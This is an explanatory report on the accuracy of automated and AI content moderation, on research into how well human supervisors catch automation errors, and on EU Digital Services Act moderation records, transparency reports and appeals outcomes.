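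*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether four general language models and four moderation systems could tell reclaimed from derogatory uses of three slurs, one each against Black people, gay people and women. It used 300 posts from an earlier dataset, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for which at least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Agreement between the systems and these labels was measured by *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the slur against Black people, it was negative for nearly every system, and the highest value was 0.04.

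One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The test is a little unfair to WildGuard, which its developers designed for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. ShieldGemma, a Google system, reads a written policy and returns the probability of a violation. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's score on the test improved because it became more lenient overall, and it hardly got better at telling the two uses apart.

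The audit does not show how the newest models would perform, because the general models in it, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024. The community members also answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group in question, which a moderator often cannot know.

*Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems on about 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, and one system could apply different standards to different target groups. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from the French company Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in plainly positive sentences. PsyPost reports that Mistral's tool and Perspective API also tended to flag positive sentences about groups such as white nationalists. The comparison measures consistency between systems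 but cannot show which system was right, because the researchers had not yet compared the results with human judgements.

There is less evidence on dialects. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) points out that nobody had evaluated Arabic-centred language models on sexist comments in Arabic. It provides 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, each labelled separately by three native speakers of the dialect. A test that treats Arabic as one language could fail to show that a system works well on Egyptian Arabic but badly on Moroccan Arabic.

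### When reviewers disagree

Percent agreement exaggerates how well reviewers agree about rare violations. If two people each marked 1% of posts at random, they would agree on about 98% of posts. When Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label scams, the annotators gave the same answer for more than 97% of tweets, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. For the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50, which is usually called moderate agreement.

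Their data also show how much a classifier's measured precision depends on the choice of reference label. Of 423 tweets that at least one of three annotators had marked as hateful, exactly two annotators had marked 151 and all three had marked 103. A classifier that flagged all 423 tweets and no others would have a precision of 100% if one vote were enough to label a tweet hateful, 60% if two were required, and 24% if all three were required.

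Alipour and colleagues measured disagreement in real moderation by analysing 4.3 million approvals and removals made over five years by volunteers and simple bots in 24 Reddit communities. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that two moderators had made opposite decisions on it. Disputes were relatively common over trolling, where the author's intention is hard to read, and rare over formatting rules. The true rate of disagreement may well be higher, since a case could count as disputed only if a second moderator acted on it. However, most of these communities deal with politics or other controversial subjects, so disagreement may be less common elsewhere.

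Many disputes were corrections of bots. In 93% of cases where a bot acted first and a person last, the bot removed the content and the person then approved it, with no action in between. When people disagreed with each other, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 days more experience.

Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models the rules of each community and asked them to approve or remove comments. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that people had decided without dispute and 0.51 on cases that divided human moderators. It did nearly as well on cases where people had corrected a bot as on undisputed ones, which suggests that many of the bots' mistakes were easy to spot.

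Even trained reviewers leave errors in the reference labels. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked 500 comments labelled by professional raters and concluded that the raters might have missed enough violations to limit a perfect model's measured precision to 92%, because the test would count correct detections of those violations as false positives. Comparing a model with several reviewers is more informative. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that human moderators agreed with each other on 83% to 92% of posts when judging rudeness, while language models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91%. A model within that range disagrees with a moderator about as often as another person would, but it may make different mistakes and make them more often about some groups.

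### Volume, speed and context

The volume of posts is a very strong argument for automation. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. If each reviewer read 100 posts an hour, Bluesky would need about 4,700 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day to read each post once. Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so about 53 copies could process every post.

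The number of errors also grows with volume. At the rates in the random sample, Gemma 4 would flag about 160,000 Bluesky posts a day, and most of them, about 93,000, would be harmless. No platform could defend removing that many harmless posts without review, however quickly it acted.

The results support using software to decide what people should read first. In the Twitter data, about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If a million tweets included 2,900 hateful ones, reviewers could find about 1,450 of them by reading 32,000 tweets, or one hateful tweet for every 22 read. Even with this ranking, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that as many moderators as Twitter reported having would have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.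 Their simulation assumes that reviewers act promptly and recognise every hateful tweet they see, which is optimistic given how often the annotators disagreed.

Tests support critics' claim that automated moderation misses context. All three models in *Moderating Harm* struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's AI systems often remove acceptable posts, particularly in languages other than English. In Meta's own tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, but an average like this could improve while accuracy in a less common language got worse.

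People also make mistakes with context, but they still seem to do better than automated systems in difficult cases. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared language models with professional reviewers who check whether videos are suitable for advertising. The reviewers were more accurate, especially on complex or nuanced material. However, a senior member of the reviewers' own team judged their accuracy, so the standard may have favoured them.

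Automation can also spare people from looking at disturbing material, a benefit that accuracy tests do not measure. This benefit is likely to be greatest for graphic images, which software can often detect without understanding a conversation. Bluesky already uses software to apply its labels for pornography, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators decide what counts as rude, intolerant or threatening.

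## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Utilities and platforms often rely on a person to catch automated systems' errors. Researchers can test whether this works by comparing the decisions of people alone, software alone and the two together, or by planting errors and counting how many the supervisor notices.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as many tasks as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

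Taking over a process usually demands more skill than running it normally, because something is already wrong, but these skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early for this purpose, which an operator responding to an alarm cannot do.

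Monitoring automation is also difficult. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the operator cannot check that decision in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Bainbridge's remedies include automation that fails obviously, a short period of manual control in each shift, and simulator practice. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Her examples come from chemical plants and aircraft with conventional automation, but the argument does not depend on how the software makes its decisions.

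### Automation bias, vigilance and lost skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that their accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestions were correct and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The difference in accuracy combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

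Better software can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People can fail to benefit from good advice, too. In another experiment, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

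*Vigilance decline* is a fall in detection during a long watch for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked servicemen to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps, and to report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour watch. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This experiment supports a weaker claim, since the men still noticed most of the double steps, but missing one failure in four would be poor performance for someone supervising a power grid.

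*Loss of skill*, or deskilling, is a decline in people's ability to do a task themselves after software takes it over. The best experimental evidence concerns a related problem, in which people never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with or without a GPT-4 assistant. Students with an ordinary chat assistant did 48% better in practice, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop in exam scores.

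Evidence from experienced professionals is less rigorous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

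### People and AI compared with the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The review reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

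The result depended on which was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One of the reviewed studies used the same experimental design for three tasks, two of which appear in this table:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
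| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found a similar pattern in experiments with newer, generative AI systems such as language models. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments and checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in the underlying data could be common.

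Other researchers have challenged the pessimistic reading of the 2024 review. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the follow-up found a larger loss, which suggests that the better results in those years were not the start of a lasting improvement.

A more serious challenge comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical participant had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. With feedback, person and software together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12, and without it they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally.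 The difference was larger when the software also explained its suggestions, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. This is plausible, because people cannot learn to spot misleading explanations unless they find out which suggestions were wrong.

The quality of the software's confidence scores also matters. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI adviser was right 66% of the time, but some gave confidence scores that better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. AUC measures this separation, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. An increase of 0.1 in AUC went with an improvement of about two percentage points in the combined result of person and AI, relative to the better of the two alone. The 2024 review had found no overall benefit from showing confidence, perhaps because it grouped informative scores with uninformative ones.

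In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The review is therefore much better evidence about a human in the loop than about a human on the loop, who may watch for weeks before anything goes wrong.

### When an override helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, provide a way to calculate what a supervisor adds. Suppose the person and the software each answer yes or no, and the final decision follows them whenever they agree. The person then changes the software's result only by overriding it, so

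final accuracy − software's accuracy = *C* − *D*

where *C* is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a wrong decision, and *D* is the share in which the person overrules a right one. A supervisor improves accuracy only if *C* is larger than *D*.

As software becomes more accurate, the largest possible *C* falls and the largest possible *D* rises. In the table, the software makes 1,000 decisions and the supervisor corrects 60% of its errors. The last column gives the share of right decisions that this supervisor could overrule before doing more harm than good.

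| Software's accuracy | Errors | Errors corrected | Right decisions the supervisor can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 580 | 348 | 83% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

The first row matches the precision of the language model Gemma 4 on ordinary Bluesky posts. More than half of the posts the model flags are harmless, so almost any attentive reviewer would improve on its removals. An operator who approves the plans of a very reliable switching program could easily make the results worse.

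This calculation counts all errors as equally harmful. If approving a dangerous switching plan does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the operator in the third row could reject about 12% of good plans and still prevent more harm than they cause. Organisations that want a person to prevent rare disasters should therefore estimate the harm from each kind of error, since the person may seem useless if judged on accuracy alone.

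The supervisor's 60% may also fall as the software improves. Across seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which people were less likely to correct the software when it was much better than they were. People and software together could still outperform either alone, even with some automation bias, when they made different mistakes.

### Evidence from the four settings

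Two studies have examined grid operators using a program that recommends actions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAT, an early prototype based on a neural network, in a replica control room. ACAT recommended ways to prepare a simulated grid for the loss of a component. The pilot's only participant worked through seven scenarios with and without the tool.

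The participant took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, and nearly twice as long in one of them. He trusted his written procedures more than ACAT in most scenarios. ACAT recommended disconnecting customers too often, and he solved every scenario without doing so. It also identified substations by number, while operators know them by name. Even though he distrusted ACAT, his changes to the grid were less disruptive with it in two scenarios.

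Developers can use these results to fix ACAT, but can learn almost nothing from them about operators in general. The participant saw each scenario more than once and became faster with practice. In one scenario he repeated from memory a solution he had already found. Even a large difference in his times could be due to the order of the scenarios or his own habits.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied GridOptions, a program already in use at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. GridOptions uses optimisation to propose several ways to prevent overloads during the next 24 hours, and operators choose among them. All eight of its users completed 11 set tasks, four of them flawlessly and the others with one or more questions. The operators rated their trust in AI tools at 69 out of 100 on average. Three of them also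 rated the program's usability, at 92, but the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the tasks.

The study shows that TenneT's operators can use GridOptions. It did not compare their decisions with and without the program, and it included no poor suggestions, so it cannot show whether GridOptions improves decisions or whether operators would notice its mistakes. Two of the five researchers also work for TenneT.

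Some evidence from content moderation is encouraging. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* describes a pilot in a real review queue in which help from a language model raised precision and recall by 9 to 11 percentage points. That help included filtering out harmless posts beforehand and pointing out reviewers' possible mistakes, so the result does not isolate the effect of showing reviewers a suggested decision. If such a suggestion causes automation bias, a reviewer's agreement is no longer independent evidence that the removal was right.

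Comparable experiments with road traffic operators and on-call engineers are hard to find, so conclusions about them have to draw on studies of other jobs. A traffic operator who supervises hundreds of signals has a vigilance problem much like the one Mackworth studied, except that drivers' complaints may reveal some faults. An engineer woken at night by a database alarm probably has the most difficulty with the problem Bainbridge describes, having to act before understanding what the system is doing.

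### The dispute over mandatory oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, but Green found that the evidence mostly contradicts this. He argues that requiring oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. If the system later harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision.

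Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Defenders of oversight reply that people fail under bad conditions, which organisations can change. On this view, oversight works if the person has enough time, useful information, real authority and a usable way to stop the system. The EDPS gives a similar list, but with the person's intentions instead of time. The Polish advisers who rarely overrode the algorithm that sorted job seekers lacked several of these conditions.

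Defenders of oversight can cite the Polish case as an example of what happens without the right conditions, while Green's supporters can cite it as evidence of what a legal requirement for oversight usually produces, because good conditions cost money. The experiments support the defenders' claim that conditions matter, and also Green's claim that nobody should assume a supervisor helps, especially when the software is more accurate than the person. His demand for evidence in advance seems right, and the defenders' conditions indicate what to measure.

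### Measuring effective oversight

An organisation can turn each condition into a test:

| Condition | Test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Simulate a failure without warning | Share of runs with a correct intervention before harm occurs |
| Information | Plant errors among correct decisions | Share of errors caught, and share of correct decisions overruled |
| Authority | Follow up real and test overrides | Share that take effect, and any penalty for the person |
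| A way to stop the system | Order a stop during operation | Time until the system reaches a safe state |

Operators who respond fast enough on average may still act too late in some runs. Suppose a relay will disconnect an overloaded line after 10 minutes. Operators might relieve the overload in 6 minutes on average but take more than 10 in one run out of ten, so oversight would fail in a tenth of such events. If even the fastest operator needs longer than the time available, an assurance case cannot count the operator as a safeguard against that failure.

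The test should also score what operators actually do. In one scenario, the participant in Wenskovitch and colleagues' study found a complete solution in a trial simulation but applied a shorter version to the simulated live grid, which left some components over their limits. The study's "system penalty", which adds up how far each component exceeds its limits, detected the difference.

Planted errors need to resemble real ones. A small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the share a supervisor catches: if a supervisor catches 20 out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. The results may also be too optimistic if one decision in ten is wrong during the test but only one in a thousand is wrong in normal work, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare events. Bainbridge warns against making a working system fail more often to keep operators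 alert, since they would stop trusting it. Utilities can avoid this by using simulators, and platforms can add old posts to the review queue for which the correct decision is well established.

A platform could show a suggested decision to half its reviewers, chosen at random, and hide it from the rest. If the reviewers who saw the suggestions missed more of the planted errors, the difference would measure automation bias directly. Telling reviewers afterwards which items were planted would also give them the feedback that most of the experiments lacked.

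Override rates may be low because the software is excellent or because staff are afraid to contradict it. Planting errors helps to distinguish these explanations. If supervisors privately identify an error but let the decision stand, they have enough information but probably lack the authority to override it.

A stop button needs testing because stopping can cause harm. If an operator halts a feeder-switching program after it has isolated the damage but before it has closed the tie switch, customers who could have had power remain without it. In a moderation system, stopping new removals does not restore posts already removed, so the test should include restoring them.

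The European project AI4REALNET has designed broader tests for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, including simulated failures, cyberattacks, and measures of workload and trust. Trust ratings are easy to collect but cannot replace tests with planted errors, because a supervisor may trust a system completely and miss every mistake it makes. Organisations should also repeat the tests regularly, because a supervisor who passes in the first year may lose the necessary skills while the automation works well.

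## Records of moderation decisions and appeals

Experiments can estimate how well reviewers catch an automated system's mistakes, but not how many mistakes a platform made in a given year. Records created under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) might help estimate that number. The DSA requires any service that hosts users' content to explain each restriction to the person affected. Online platforms must also file a copy of the explanation in a public database and regularly publish totals. Users can contest a decision within the platform or before an outside body.

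The decisions in these records come from keyword filters, lists of known files, machine-learning classifiers, language models and people. A public entry shows how automated a decision was but not what kind of automation was used, so a reader cannot tell whether a fixed rule or a language model removed a post.

### One removed photograph

In 2025 Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, the picture showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta.

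Meta owed the photographer a *statement of reasons*, the explanation the DSA requires for each restriction of a user's content or account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the statement must include the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and how to seek redress.

Meta also had to send a version without personal data to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. As of early September 2026, 367 platforms had filed 3.8 billion statements there over the previous 180 days. The entries do not include the content they concern, so nobody outside Meta could find this photograph's entry among the 184 million statements Facebook filed in the second half of 2025, or check whether the photograph broke a rule.

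The removal would also have counted towards the totals in Facebook's *transparency report*. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the largest platforms publish these reports every six months and must include the error rates of their automated systems. Since July 2025 all platforms have had to use a common template. Its categories match those of the database, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), so anyone can compare the reports with the database.

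The photographer could appeal both through Meta's internal complaint system and to a certified outside body. In December 2025 the photographer chose Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six social media platforms and is free for users. Its reviewers looked at the photograph, overturned the removal and recommended restoring it for users over 18. Such decisions do not bind platforms, but Meta restored the photograph in March 2026.

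### How much an entry explains

Brandes used a language model to apply grading rules to 25 real database entries, each from a different platform, and checked the results. Eighteen entries had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and under a stricter reading the number rose to 24. Most of the 18 only restated the rule or category, described the process or named no rule. The clearest explanation named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The database has no field for a route of appeal, so none of the entries gave one, although the notice to the user must include it.

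Twenty-three of these entries came from a single day, so they can't support an estimate about billions of others. However, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found similar vagueness in 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, covering eight months around the June 2024 European elections. On average, platforms gave a catch-all category, "scope of platform service", as the reason for 41% of decisions, compared with 43% when the database was new. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

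More specific labels can make the database useful. Statements from LinkedIn surged on 11 September 2024, and many were categorised as harm to civic discourse or elections. This allowed Tessa and colleagues to trace the surge to comments posted about 45 days earlier that contained election misinformation. For most of the other surges they examined, the entries were too vague to show whether the elections had contributed.

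Platforms may not be entirely to blame for the vagueness. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions and found that the categories overlap and fit the terms poorly, so a moderator may have several plausible choices for one decision. Part of this evidence comes from an automatic classifier whose labels matched only modestly with those of the one person who checked them.

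### What platforms label as automated

Each statement records whether automation detected the content, and separately whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. Across the database, platforms labelled 43% of decisions in the 180 days to September 2026 as fully automated. This figure is a poor guide to social media, because marketplaces file most of the statements. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that regroups the database by month, notes that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

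The newest detailed comparison of social media platforms is *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). They collected all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The last two columns of the table should match, because both count actions that platforms took to enforce their own terms without a notice from outside.

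| Platform | Statements filed (millions) | Automation label in the database | Own-initiative actions: database (millions) | Own-initiative actions: report (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 | None fully automated | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| TikTok | 169.3 | 91% fully automated | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Pinterest | 169.1 | 99% partly automated | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| Instagram | 53.2 | None fully automated | 53.1 | 55.9 |
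| YouTube | 51.9 | Far less automation than in its report | 0.2, plus 49.0 for adverts | 30.0, plus 48.3 for adverts |
| Snapchat | 2.5 | Close to its report | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| X | 0.2 | Almost none automated | None | 20.9 |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 | Far less automation than in its report | 0.2 | 4.0 |

TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up about a quarter of the 630 million. In an earlier study, *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and concluded that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. Whether that is also true of the newer data depends largely on whether partly automated decisions count as automated.

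Some of the labels are hard to believe. Nearly all of X's statements concern synthetic images, video or audio, and X says that people decided practically all of these cases without any automation on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram report extensive use of automation in their transparency reports but labelled no database entry as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes the same contradiction in earlier data. If Facebook removed the Czech photograph in the second half of 2025, the entry was not labelled "fully automated", even if no person looked at the picture.

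### Database against report

YouTube reported about 175 times as many own-initiative actions on user content as it filed in the database. The two records also disagreed on actions that followed an outside notice of illegal content. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 of these in the database but counted 2,961 in its report, while X counted 388,095 in its report and filed none in that category in the database. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems produce the two records. For most platforms, therefore, neither record is a reliable count of what moderators and software did.

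Platforms must file statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 18 days at TikTok and 31 days at X, which filed almost nothing in the first eight weeks of the period. In the 2024 data, Tessa and colleagues also found more than 12,000 TikTok statements from one day with a removal date earlier than the publication date. These were about 0.1% of that day's total, but TikTok could have caught them with a simple date check.

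Automatic checks of this kind can miss faulty or false records. Brandes introduced single faults into three artificial decision records, making 164 defective versions. A standard format check rejected the 51 versions that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including some with an important field left empty. Brandes also wrote a record that falsely reported a split vote as unanimous. It passed even the stricter checks Brandes had designed, because the falsehood could be detected only by comparing the record with one kept by someone else. Comparing the database with the transparency reports is a weak version of that test, since the same company writes both.

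The error rates in the transparency reports cannot be checked against a second record. For its automated moderation, Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Accuracy can be this high despite the low recall because violations are so rare. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%. Social Media Today quotes TikTok's description of these decisions as "being confirmed as correct", but it is unclear from the quotation who confirmed them.

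YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for adverts. The first figure probably reflects how YouTube defined recall more than how its software performs. Taken literally, it would mean that the software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations by users. Platforms also had to break their figures down by language, which might have revealed the differences between languages that independent tests have found. However, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages.

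### Fifty million reversals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. This is a substantial remedy for the people concerned, but the Commission did not report how many reversals came too late to matter.

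The 30% does not measure the platforms' error rate, because users choose which decisions to contest. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts. The first is wrong about 500 of them, and users contest 150 of those wrong removals and 350 of the 9,500 correct ones. The second is wrong about 3,000, and users contest one removal in twenty whether or not it was right, which again gives 150 justified complaints and 350 unjustified ones. If both platforms judge every complaint correctly, each reverses 150 of 500 contested decisions, or 30%, even though the first was wrong about 5% of its removals and the second about 30%.

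Platforms also judge the complaints against themselves. If the second platform's staff wrongly rejected half of the justified complaints, its reversal rate would fall to 15% without any improvement in its original decisions. Some discretion is unavoidable, because platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports that content was illegal. When a user complains about one of these decisions, the company that wrote the rule also decides what it means.

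A low reversal rate could mean that moderation is good or that the complaints team is reluctant to reverse decisions. A rising rate could mean worse moderation, fairer review or a complaint button that is easier to find. The rate is more useful when broken down, for example by language. If a platform reversed 60% of contested removals in one language and 20% in another, it would have good reason to examine its moderation in the first language, although differences in who complains might still explain the gap.

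### Disputes outside the platform

Review by an outside body removes the conflict of interest, but the cases reviewed are still a selected sample. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its scope and contained enough information. By the end of the period it had made 10,285 decisions, on average 65 days after a dispute arrived.

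In most of these cases, the reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe never saw the content. They ask the platform for it, and if it does not arrive within 30 days, they may make a *default decision* in the user's favour. They made 7,378 default decisions. In the other 2,907 cases they reviewed the content, and they overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times (59%) and upheld it 1,193 times. The 59% rate excludes default decisions because they show only that the platform did not supply the content. Counting them as overturned would raise the rate to 88%.

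| Dispute | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the user's content | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up content that someone wanted removed | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the user's account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

(The default figure for suspensions is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

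Reviewers judge whether a decision followed the platform's own policies and do not take disputes about whether content is illegal. The Czech photographer's success was not unusual, as reviewers overturned 111 disputed removals for adult nudity and upheld 118. They overturned 65% of disputed removals under the rules on restricted goods and services.

The 63% figure for content left up depends heavily on who complained. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted about half of the reviewed cases, and reviewers sided with them 68% of the time. Such groups look for posts that appear to break the rules, so the 63% figure measures how often platforms fail to act on posts that informed critics picked out. It does not apply to all the posts platforms leave up.

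The largest gap in the records concerns account suspensions. More than 5,000 disputes over suspensions were eligible, including more than 4,600 about Facebook and Instagram. In the Facebook and Instagram disputes, reviewers asked for the last piece of content that had supposedly broken the rules, but Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 cases. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes said that they could not find the content, sent only the text of the user's profile, or claimed that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the DSA's dispute procedure. The 35% overturn rate covers only suspensions for which a platform supplied the evidence, and these may well differ from the rest.

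A user who wins a dispute may not get their post or account back. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the cases from the three organisations and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It does not receive consistent information about the rest of its decisions, so it cannot say how often platforms restored the posts or accounts of users who won.

The Commission reports that outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the decisions in closed cases. The Commission does not separate default decisions, so the 52% is not directly comparable with the 59%.

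### Changes in automation since 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and serious violations. For lesser violations, it would generally wait for someone to report a post before acting. Meta wanted to remove fewer harmless posts, at the risk of leaving up more harmful ones.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes continued to fall as the company used automation more selectively. It puts precision across all removals worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta first published this measure that quarter, after it had changed its use of automation, and gave no earlier value. The report also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so that limit would allow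 more than 100 million wrongful removals.

Evidence on the harmful posts left up is similarly unclear. Meta estimates *prevalence*, the share of what users see that breaks a rule, by having people label a sample. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence was steady for most kinds of violation but rose on both platforms for nudity and graphic violence, and on Facebook for bullying. Meta attributes the increases largely to new training and procedures for the labelers. If so, the figures can't be used to tell whether the January change exposed users to more harm, because the measurement changed too.

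Three months later, the results were mixed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook fell from about 0.19% to 0.15% after Meta adjusted its automatic detection. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta again attributes to labelling. A software bug also more than doubled the number of false positives for a short time.

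It is also unclear how far the January change applies in Europe. In its report for the second half of 2025 under the EU's disinformation code, Meta wrote that it was still evaluating its practices in light of the announcement. The Transparency Database covers only the EU, so it may show little of the change's effect.

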